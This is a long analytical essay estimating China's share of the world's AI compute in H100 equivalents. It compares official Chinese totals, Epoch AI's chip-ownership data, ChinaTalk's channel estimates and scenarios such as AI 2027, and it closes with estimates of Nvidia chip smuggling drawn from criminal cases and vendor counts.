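The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Scaling up China's capacity in the dataset to account for this gives 550,000 to 1.1 million H100e in March 2025. The upper end is about 11 percent of Dean's world total of 10 million for that month. But with so little coverage, a single machine can noticeably change the estimate. In the same data, China's share rises from 20 percent in 2019 to 40 percent in early 2022 before falling to 15 percent, and Pilz and colleagues don't know whether the peak was real.

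Gaps in coverage may also make China's share look too high. Pilz and colleagues probably capture government machines much better than corporate ones, and local governments and state-owned companies build many of China's AI centers. Google rarely publishes where it installs its own chips, and the dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, so some of the largest American fleets are partly or wholly missing. Chinese owners may have become more secretive, which could make China's share look too low, but Pilz and colleagues conclude that this hasn't affected their coverage. They also cross-checked the national shares against other data and consider them robust. The dataset counts machines by location, so China could use a larger share of compute than the 11 percent located there.

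### Europe 2031: 11.5 percent of the power, 5 percent of the chips

Europe 2031, a more recent forecast, also gives China a double-digit share, but of the world's AI power capacity. It projects that this share will rise from 11.5 percent to about 15 percent by 2031. Measured in H100 equivalents, the starting share is only about 5 percent.

Europe 2031 starts from AI 2027's compute supplement, which projected 435 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by 2030, and assumes slower growth. It expects supply chain shortages, mainly of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, to cut annual growth from about 2.2x now to 1.25x by 2031. Global AI compute then rises from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 373 in 2031. As a check, Europe 2031 estimates that about 700 extreme-ultraviolet machines will exist by then, and that half their capacity could produce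 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI compute.

In this forecast, China grows from about 3.5 gigawatts to 56. The forecast takes its European figures from a database of individual data centers and its Chinese figures from forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. The 15 percent figure therefore comes from the same group as *Why America Wins* and doesn't independently confirm it.

If Chinese hardware still draws about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's in 2031, 15 percent of the world's gigawatts will be only 6.6 percent of its H100e. To reach a tenth of H100e, China would have to lower that ratio to about 1.6. Better Chinese chips might do that, but Europe 2031 doesn't forecast it.

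The scenario's alternative ending better supports the case for a lasting share. In it, Europe triples its share to 15 percent by attracting American investment and chips. The US loses about 9 points and China only about 1.5, because China is separating its chip supply from the West's and so is less affected when American chips go elsewhere.

### China's official totals

China's government publishes its own count of what it calls intelligent computing power, measured in exaflops (EFLOPS). One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Xiong Jijun, a vice minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, gave a figure of 788 exaflops for the end of June 2025 in a speech, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), a news report on that year's China Computing Power Conference. His colleague Zhang Yunming gave 1,882 exaflops for the end of March 2026 at a press conference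 that April, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

A second agency, the National Data Administration, publishes a separate count in its annual report on "Digital China", which gives 1.59 million petaflops (1,590 exaflops) for the end of 2025. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the director of the National Institute of Data Development as giving 2.4 million petaflops for the end of June 2026.

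These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing their precision, since the same chip performs several times as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 32. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua, shows that the National Data Administration labels its total FP16, or 16-bit operations. Tao gives the ministry's 788 the same label. The evidence for the ministry's 1,882 is indirect. Interpolating between the Data Administration's December and June figures gives about 1,950 exaflops for the end of March, within 4 percent of the ministry's number, so the ministry almost certainly used 16 bits there too.

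AI 2027 rates an H100 at 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is its 16-bit speed, so one official exaflop equals 1,000 H100e. Dividing by Dean's world stock, interpolated to the same dates, gives China's share:

| End of | Official total (exaflops) | H100e | World stock | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.79M | 12.4M | 6.4% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.59M | 18.0M | 8.8% |
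| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.88M | 22.0M | 8.6% |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | 2.40M | 26.8M | 8.9% |

If the ministry had counted 8-bit operations, its 1,882 exaflops would be 941,000 H100e, or 4.3 percent. Dean's figure for the global stock is a forecast from April 2025, but later sales data are fairly close to it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis that draws on Epoch AI's data, counts about 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022. Without the 8-bit assumption, China's share of that total in March 2026 would be 9.4 percent.

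The official totals rise by 1.6 million H100e between mid-2025 and mid-2026, close to the 1.5 million that AI 2027 has China adding over the same period. But they start and end lower, going from 0.8 million to 2.4 million, while the scenario goes from 1.5 million to 3 million. The scenario may have started too high, or the official count may miss some chips, since a company with smuggled Nvidia processors has little reason to report them to a ministry.

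It is harder to tell whether China's share really jumped in the second half of 2025. The doubling from 788 to 1,590 exaflops comes from comparing two agencies' figures, and the agencies may not count the same facilities. But the ministry's own figures grow almost as fast, at an annualized 3.2x, compared with about 2.2x for the world in Dean's forecast. The market research firm IDC had expected much less. Tao cites its projections of 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025 and 2,782 for 2028, but the Data Administration's total had already reached 2,400 by mid-2026. Either China built far more than IDC expected, the government widened its count, or both.

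### Which chips the government counts

Beijing Municipal Government's *名词解释*, a glossary of data center terms, defines an intelligent computing center as one that provides compute from server clusters built on GPUs, FPGAs (reprogrammable chips) and similar processors. It sets no minimum performance, so H20s, older Nvidia chips and weak domestic processors would all qualify. Dean's cut-off excludes many of them. Subtracting ChinaTalk's figure of 380,000 H100e for chips below the cut-off from the March 2026 total leaves 1.5 million and lowers China's share to 6.8 percent.

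Chinese institutions have also published very different totals for the same year. *中国算力发展指数白皮书(2023年)* (2023), a white paper on computing power from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, gives China 180 exaflops in 2022 when it counts facilities and 302 when it adds up six years of server shipments. It puts the larger figure at 33 percent of the world's total, but this isn't a share of AI compute, because it includes more than 20 million general-purpose servers and only 820,000 AI servers. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the previous year's edition of the Digital China report, gives total computing power as 280 exaflops in 32-bit operations. Much of the apparent growth from that figure to the 1,590 exaflops of a year later comes from the change of unit and category.

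Outsiders can't audit these totals, and the government monitors only part of the capacity. In *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, Gao (2025) reports that a new national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops in December 2025. If that figure is also in 16-bit operations, it is 54 percent of the official total for that month.

The official totals cover only facilities in China, so adding the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad raises the share. In March 2026 China was only 320,000 H100e short of a tenth of the world stock, and ChinaTalk's central estimate of rented compute is more than three times that. This is the best argument that China uses more than 10 percent of the world's compute, because it doesn't depend on the 15 percent figure from the supercomputer dataset or on a generous guess about smuggling. It does depend on the official totals being roughly right.

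ChinaTalk's estimates provide two checks on the official total of 1.88 million H100e. Its tally of chips by source puts about 1.8 million H100e inside China. Its second estimate, based on how many chips Chinese companies need to serve their users and train their models, gives a minimum of about 558,000 H100e, including a training cluster of about 128,000. ChinaTalk raises this figure to 2.8 million by assuming that the whole fleet runs at only 20 percent of capacity. The official total falls well within that range, but the range is too wide to be a strong check.

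The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) makes a much larger claim. It reprints a South China Morning Post article that compares the 1,882 exaflops with the total for China's entries in the Top500. The article concedes that the two aren't directly comparable. The Top500 uses a more demanding arithmetic standard, under which China's total would shrink to between 120 and 230 exaflops, and China had stopped submitting its best machines. The 6,000-fold ratio is also out of date. The Stack (2026) reports that a machine in Shenzhen called LineShine topped the June 2026 list with 2.198 exaflops, which by itself brings the ratio below 900. LineShine has only general-purpose processors and no AI chips, so a high or low total on the list is a poor guide to AI compute.

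### From a national share to a single project

A tenth of the world's compute won't train a leading model if it is split among dozens of companies. *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. In the essay's scenario, Beijing starts a single national effort in 2026 with 10 percentage points of China's 15 percent share, while the leading American company grows to between 15 and 20 percent. The national effort would then have at least half the leader's compute.

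In AI 2027, China's leadership creates the Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant in mid-2026 and directs more than 80 percent of new chips there. A collective led by DeepCent uses almost half of the country's AI compute. The rest still runs recommendation algorithms and other services, or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be useful. At first the companies share only ideas, but by the end of the year they share model weights and divide up tasks among their data centers.

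In the footnotes, the zone itself holds less than a tenth of the world's compute through August 2027:

| | Zone | Part of China's compute | Implied national total | Zone's share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 2M H100e | 40% | 5.0M | 4.5% |
| August 2027 | 5M H100e | 60% | 8.3M | 7.1% |

With the chips it uses outside the zone, DeepCent has 6.25 million H100e in August, or about 9 percent of the world's.

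The February figure of 2 million H100e in the zone is a little high. It equals 80 percent of the 2.5 million H100e that China adds in AI 2027 as its compute doubles from early 2026. But the zone only starts receiving chips in mid-2026, when China already has 3 million. Eighty percent of what China adds after that is 1.6 million, about a third of the national total, so the other 400,000 would have to be older chips moved from elsewhere. The August figure of 5 million is more plausible, because the zone reaches it if it gets at least 90 percent of the 3.3 million added since February.

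The comparison with OpenBrain is looser. According to a footnote, in February OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute and the other American companies together have five times DeepCent's. These ratios match the August shares, when DeepCent has 10 percent of the world's compute, OpenBrain 20 and all American companies 70. But in February, 10 percent of the world's compute is about 4.5 million H100e, or 90 percent of China's total, and the zone holds only 40 percent of that total. The scenario seems to treat the whole country as one project months earlier than its own footnotes support. The August footnotes put OpenBrain's compute at 2.3 times DeepCent's instead of 2.

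The scenario's split of 70 percent for America and 10 percent for China also leaves 20 percent for everyone else, twice as much as in *Why America Wins*. Both documents give a Chinese project a tenth of the world's compute, but *Why America Wins* assumes the project pools two thirds of a large national share, while the scenario assumes it pools nearly all of a smaller one. If China has only the 9 percent that its official totals imply and rents nothing abroad, even pooling all of it would not reach a tenth.

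The AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative because China centralizes almost everything within about a year, while the US barely centralizes at all. In AI 2027, the US government considers centralizing too, by giving other American companies' data centers to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of global compute from 20 to 50 percent and cancel China's advantage from pooling.

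AI 2027 mostly skips the problem of supplying power to the zone. Its footnotes list 2 gigawatts for the zone in February and 4 in August, or 1.0 and then 0.8 kilowatts per H100e. A real Ascend data center in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI tracks needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, the zone's 5 million H100e in August would draw 10.5 gigawatts. A mix with many smuggled Nvidia chips would draw less, but by AI 2027's count, more than half of the compute that China adds in the year to mid-2026 comes from Huawei. China may have plenty of electricity nationally and still struggle to deliver that much to one site.

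Real data on pooling are sparse. Gao's 2025 dispatch put 80 percent of China's intelligent computing resources in eight national hub regions, and by mid-2026 the figure was nearly 90 percent, according to Internet Info Agency. Much less can be scheduled centrally. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an article carried by a state trade-promotion body, reports that the national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can schedule 110,000 petaflops, up from 96,000 in December. That is about 7 percent of the official total for the end of 2025, whereas AI 2027 has nearly 50 percent working for DeepCent's collective by mid-2026. The platform exists to share spare capacity, not to run a national AGI project, and Beijing could presumably requisition far more than it schedules today. But the scenario requires it to do so at a speed the platform has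 never shown.

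## The case that China holds about 5 percent

The lowest well-documented estimate comes from Epoch AI's count of who owns the world's AI chips, launched in April 2026. Epoch AI reported that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. That is less than half of AI 2027's 12 percent. Europe 2031 also puts the share at 5 percent, but it uses Epoch AI's data, so it is not independent evidence.

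The count starts from chip sales, which most chipmakers must disclose to investors, so it doesn't depend on the Chinese government's totals or on guesses about smuggling.

### From chip sales to chip owners

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each of the five makers it covers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) has sold. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from computing hardware in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to the *Methodology* for the sales data. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's revenue among its chip models, using what the company tells investors, and works out the number of chips from estimated prices.

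The next step assigns the chips to owners, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data gives the rules. Google's own chips go to Google, Amazon's to Amazon, and all of Huawei's to Chinese customers. Most AMD chips go to Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia's customers are harder to separate, so Epoch AI combines three kinds of evidence:

- **Earnings statements.** Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue.
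- **Analyst reports.** Bloomberg's analysts gave Microsoft 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta 9.3 percent. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000.
- **Capital spending.** If Meta's part of Nvidia's data center revenue had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised Meta to about 13 percent.

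It also adjusts for bulk discounts. If large buyers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less per chip, they get (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the market average. With *h* at a half and *d* between 5 and 10 percent, they get 3 to 6 percent more.

Almost none of this affects the estimate of China's share. If Epoch AI has attributed too many chips to Microsoft and too few to Meta, the error moves compute from one American company to another. The estimate of China's share depends only on the world total and a separate estimate of Chinese purchases.

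For Nvidia, that estimate assumes that Chinese customers bought all the chips designed to meet US export rules (the A800, H800 and H20), plus 10 to 20 percent of the A100s sold before the October 2022 controls. The median is 400,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's tally, which takes its Huawei and AMD numbers from Epoch AI, supplies the rest:

| Chips that Chinese companies own | H100e |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, official sales since 2022 | 400,000 |
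| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 701,000 |
| AMD | 22,000 |
| Total | 1,123,000 |

That is 5.6 percent of 20 million. More than 60 percent of the Chinese count comes from Huawei, which isn't a listed company, so the evidence for the Chinese count is weaker than for the American one.

The difference between 5.6 percent and "just over 5" probably comes from an error. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the launch version counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which made the world total about a million H100e too high. The same Chinese chips are 5.3 percent of that inflated total of 21 million. Epoch AI corrected the total nine days after the launch.

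Epoch AI calculates that the five big American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about 5 million H100e, more than four times as much as all the Chinese companies in the table combined.

### The world total

The 20 million H100e are the chips that the five makers had sold by the end of 2025. Dean's April 2025 forecast for that date was about 10 percent lower, at 18 million, but it was for installed chips. New chips take weeks or months to come online. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

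With a one-quarter delay, then, Dean's forecast was about 12 percent too high, which is very good for a forecast made by multiplying two growth rates. But his starting point and growth rate both differed from Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which puts it at about 6.7 million at the end of 2024. Dean started too high, at 8.5 million, and expected the stock to grow only 2.1-fold.

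A forecaster who gets the world total right can still get China's share wrong. AI 2027's forecast implies about 2.1 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, nearly twice what Epoch AI finds in official sales. Nearly all of the disagreement is about Chinese chips.

### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI is open about most of the omissions. The large ones all make China's share look too small:

| Omission or simplification | Effect on China's share if corrected |
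|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Up about 3 points |
| Chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei | Up about 1 point |
| Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | Up about 5 points, but only in the share China uses |
| Chips sold before the data begin | Probably up slightly |
| Non-Chinese makers outside the five, such as Intel | Down slightly |
| H20s and Ascends that went to buyers outside China | Down slightly |
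| Huawei chips that fall short of their ratings | Down, by an unknown amount |

Counting smuggled and rented chips as Chinese raises China's total but not the world total, because Nvidia's recorded sales already include them. The original dataset put smuggled chips in a category called "Other", along with those of smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects, and counted rented chips toward the cloud company that owns them, such as Oracle. Chips from Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese designers are missing from both totals, so adding them raises both.

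Epoch AI's 5 percent figure covers only official sales and Huawei chips. At the end of April 2026, Epoch added a separate category for smuggled chips, using the median estimate of 660,000 H100e from its own smuggling report. With those chips included, Chinese owners have about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent of the world total.

A defender of the low figure can still make two points. First, Epoch AI argued in its launch post that smuggling probably doesn't reach the millions of chips that would significantly close the gap with the hyperscalers, and its later estimate is consistent with that. Second, the chips that Chinese firms can get serviced and connect into large clusters are the ones they acquired through official channels. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service clusters of smuggled chips and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

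### ChinaTalk's count

ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e, or 14 percent, looks like a rival to Epoch AI's figure, but it mostly starts from the same data and adds the missing channels:

| Added in turn | Running total (H100e) | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's official sales and Huawei | 1.12M | 5.6% |
| Other Chinese makers | 1.33M | 6.6% |
| Smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's median | 1.78M | 8.8% |
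| Chips rented abroad, ChinaTalk's median | 2.80M | 13.9% |

(From the second row on, the world total is 20.2 million, because the other Chinese makers' chips count there too.)

The 5 percent and 14 percent figures are therefore compatible. More than half of the gap between them is rented compute, which belongs in a count of compute used but not in a count of compute owned.

ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range for each channel:

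| Channel | Median | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Epoch AI's sales data |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | An outside estimate for 2024, a simulation for 2025 |
| Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Epoch AI for Huawei, shipment counts for the rest |
| Renting | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | A simulation of known projects, scaled up for unknown ones |

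ChinaTalk's overall range is 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9 to 24 percent of the world's compute. This is too wide because its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four channels' low ends and high ends, and reaching either would require all four channels to be at the same extreme at once. If the errors are independent, combining them as the square root of the sum of squares gives roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million, or 11 to 20 percent. They probably aren't fully independent, since a firm that can't smuggle chips may rent them instead, but that substitution would narrow the range further.

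Even the bottom of the narrower range is twice Epoch AI's figure, so 5 percent isn't a plausible estimate of the compute China *uses*. A defender of that figure can argue at most that rented chips are less secure than owned ones, because Chinese firms could lose access if the US government changed a rule, and they can't easily move the chips into a national project like the one in AI 2027.

### Carnegie's model

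The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a compute model in June 2026 that sometimes comes up in this debate. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses it to estimate what a 100-megawatt AI data center would be worth over twelve years in each of ten countries, not including China. The inputs are construction and chip costs, electricity, taxes, revenue and the time it takes to get the site running.

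The main finding is that speed matters most. A year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A typical project takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

The model does not estimate China's share, but the paper presenting it quotes two figures that do. The first is that the US had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025 and China had 14 percent, which appears to contradict the 5 percent view. However, this figure counts clusters by location and closely matches the shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whose coverage is limited. It is weak evidence for or against the 5 percent view, since Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who use Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only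 verified systems.

The other estimate is that China made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the US in 2025 and will make 1 to 2 percent as many in 2026. The Hudson Institute quotes a similar estimate from IFP. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that China won't run short of electricity or land for the chips it is likely to make. If so, only chips limit China's compute, the delays that decide where everyone else builds hardly matter, and counting chips measures China's position better than counting data centers or gigawatts.

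### What 2026 has done to the share

Epoch AI's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025 because the numbers for early 2026 weren't final when it did the analysis. Its sales and import data cover a later period and suggest that China's owned share has kept falling.

According to Epoch AI, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. About 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025, going by the totals for September and December. At that growth rate, the world's stock would have reached about 39 million by the end of September 2026 and 49 million by the end of the year. Dean's forecast for the end of 2026 is 40 million, which is again close to the stock one quarter earlier. The growth is visible even in a single product line. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice what Chinese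 companies own in the table of official sales.

China's additions are much smaller. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Nvidia sold all of the 29 million H100e that the extrapolation adds this year, Huawei would produce at most 1.2 million. China's owned share, as Epoch AI defined it at launch, would then be no more than about 4.7 percent at the end of 2026. For the share to stay at 5.6 percent, Chinese companies would also need roughly 450,000 H200s from Nvidia. As of mid-May they had bought none, according to Brookings, another Washington think tank.

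Counting compute by location gives China a higher share, about 10 percent, according to Epoch AI's estimate from customs data. Epoch AI can use customs data because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, on the same count, 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the US. China's 10 percent is consistent with the running total above, which is 8.8 percent including smuggled chips but not rented compute.

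News coverage of the same data adds two details:

- China received about 18 percent of the chips by number, reports 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. An average chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of an average chip elsewhere.
- The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

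The second trend strongly supports a falling share but doesn't prove it. The 22 percent that went elsewhere in early 2026 covers Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia as well as China, and neither report gives China's portion for that period.

In a broader estimate that includes smuggled and rented chips, IFP says China can access 4.6 million H100e and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to an October 2026 summary by ServerNews, a Russian trade site. The first figure is about 12 percent of the extrapolated world stock if it describes September, or about 9 percent if it describes the end of the year. The second would be 9 percent of Dean's 100 million for the end of 2027, whereas Dean forecast 13 percent. China's share by this broader measure therefore also seems to be falling, though it is still well above 5 percent.

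### Five percent next to the leading labs

A low national share doesn't rule out a competitive national project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25M to 2.19M |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01M to 2.55M |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84M to 1.72M |
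| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61M to 1.64M |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62M | 0.55M to 0.70M |

Together, the chips that Chinese companies bought officially or from Huawei would roughly match Anthropic's compute. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to 1.78 million H100e, about the same as OpenAI's. This comparison is generous to China, because Beijing would have to take every chip from every shopping site and video app to assemble that much compute. Still, it means that AI 2027's centralized Chinese project was not hopeless as of 2025, even if China held only about 5 percent of global AI compute.

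It does make the project harder to sustain. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. By 2027, a leading lab whose share of world compute kept growing would be far ahead of a Chinese pool whose share kept shrinking, even if the two started level.

### Anthropic's 11 to 1

The low figures have also entered the policy debate, most visibly through the AI company Anthropic. Its *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two ways US-China competition could look in 2028. In the first, Washington tightens its export controls and stops Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington does neither, and Chinese models trail by only a few months.

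Anthropic argues that China's own chip production can't close the gap, and cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei has 4 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It says Chinese labs have kept up anyway through smuggled chips, data centers abroad and copying from American models. If the US tightened restrictions on Chinese access to American compute, according to an estimate Anthropic cites, it would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

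People can easily leave out the condition when they repeat the ratio, which applies to a world with stricter rules than today's. Neither scenario gives China's share as a percentage.

Anthropic credits the ratio only to "one study" and doesn't say which year it describes, whether it counts chips by owner or by user, or how much smuggling and renting it assumes the tighter rules would stop. If the US has 72 percent of the world's compute, as in Epoch AI's import data, a ratio of 11 to 1 leaves China with 6.5 percent. That is very close to the 6.6 percent in the running total above, which includes legal purchases and all Chinese makers but no smuggled or rented chips. So the 2025 figures give a ratio of roughly 11 to 1 if the new rules stop all smuggling and renting and those chips go to other users outside the US. The match may be a coincidence, since the study could have used a later year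 and quite different inputs.

With today's access, the ratio is much lower, at about 5 to 1 (the same 72 percent against ChinaTalk's 14 percent). The tighter rules would therefore have to more than double the American advantage by removing rented and smuggled chips, the two channels that are hardest to measure. If the rules stopped only half of each, China would have about 10 percent and the ratio would be about 7 to 1.

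Anthropic has a direct interest in these rules. It competes with the Chinese labs and wants the government to act against the copying of American models, including its own. It also rents nearly all of its compute in a tight market, where having fewer Chinese customers would presumably help it. Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026 and that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for data center capacity. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the Huawei figures agree with Epoch AI's. But the 11-to-1 ratio that Anthropic cites depends more than the other figures on how well its proposed policy would work. One part of that policy, a bill to restrict remote access to American chips, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate hadn't passed it when Anthropic published its paper in May.

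## How many chips are smuggled into China

Epoch AI's 5 percent figure excludes smuggled chips, while AI 2027's 12 percent includes them. Part of the gap between the two figures therefore depends on how many chips are smuggled, which smugglers try to keep out of the records.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. It estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled in through the end of 2025 (a 90 percent range), with a median of 660,000. The median is roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's compute would be smuggled.

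Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025 that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when Washington tightened its controls. Industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. Its diversion estimate is based on chips leaving the legal supply chain outside China, and its resale estimate is based on chips bought inside China. For both, it runs simulations that draw each uncertain input at random many times and record the spread of the results.

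### Criminal cases and missing servers

The diversion estimate starts from a list of publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI collected from indictments and press investigations. The list leaves out attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
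| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the compute, and both are uncertain. US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI converts this value to 80,000 chips, or about $31,000 each, and assumes that half were B200s. Prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, though they say that most of what the front company ordered ended up there. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the diverted value.

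Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in a warehouse or with another customer, so Epoch AI uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce and Justice departments have announced a criminal investigation but no charges against the company, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

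Epoch AI then makes two general corrections. It assumes that about 80 percent of what prosecutors and journalists allege is accurate, and that they have detected only about a quarter of all smuggling. The second correction matters far more. Taking the midpoint for each of the two big cases, the list shrinks from 282,000 H100e to about 190,000, and the accuracy correction brings it to about 150,000. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

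| Part of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

Epoch AI's own diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone reproduces nearly all of that range. (Epoch AI gives 10 to 80 percent as the range for the rate in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The higher figure fits the results better.)

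No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI draws on detection rates for other crimes, citing about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that offender's earlier shipments.

The 25 percent detection rate may be too low. Epoch AI applies it to the volume of chips, and big schemes are presumably easier to find than small ones, since they involve more staff, suppliers and paperwork. At 25 percent, about 460,000 H100e would have gone undetected, more than three times the entire Supermicro allegation. That would require either several more schemes of that size or a very large number of small ones.

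On the other hand, smuggling cases take a long time to become public. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, but the criminal investigation became public only in 2026. The indictment in the Supermicro case also came long after the government put a hold on the company's shipments to the front company. Investigators may already know about other shipments from 2025 that they haven't disclosed.

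### Sellers inside China

The resale estimate avoids the detection problem by counting sellers. Selling controlled chips isn't illegal in China, and sellers want customers to find them, so reporters can find them too. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

The method comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who made the main earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. They multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Epoch AI applies the same method to 2024, with 38 to 150 vendors selling about 200 to 12,000 chips each. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which gives roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates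 that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 145,000.

The number of chips per vendor is the weak input. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Journal found many sellers with only dozens of chips a month, or a few hundred a year. A total in the hundreds of thousands therefore depends on a few very large dealers, and there is good evidence that they exist. Allen cites The Information's interviews with people in eight separate networks, each of which showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One broker's order, which CNAS also describes, was $120 million for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the eight networks sold at least 16,000 H100s in total.

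The multiplication could also count some chips more than once. CNAS notes that most of the Chinese sellers in these press reports work with several distributors. If one dealer sells a server to another, who sells it to the final buyer, the server appears in both dealers' volumes.

There is less evidence on the number of vendors in 2025, and Epoch AI widens its range to between 20 and 200. It also allows for larger dealers between April and July, when the US government had blocked sales of the H20 and smuggling became more profitable. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of controlled chips in that period, nearly $400 million of it through one company, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 44,000 H100e. At that rate, a full year's total would have been about 176,000, a little over a third of Epoch AI's median for 2025. So either the newspaper's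 figure covers only part of the market or the median is too high.

### How the two estimates become one

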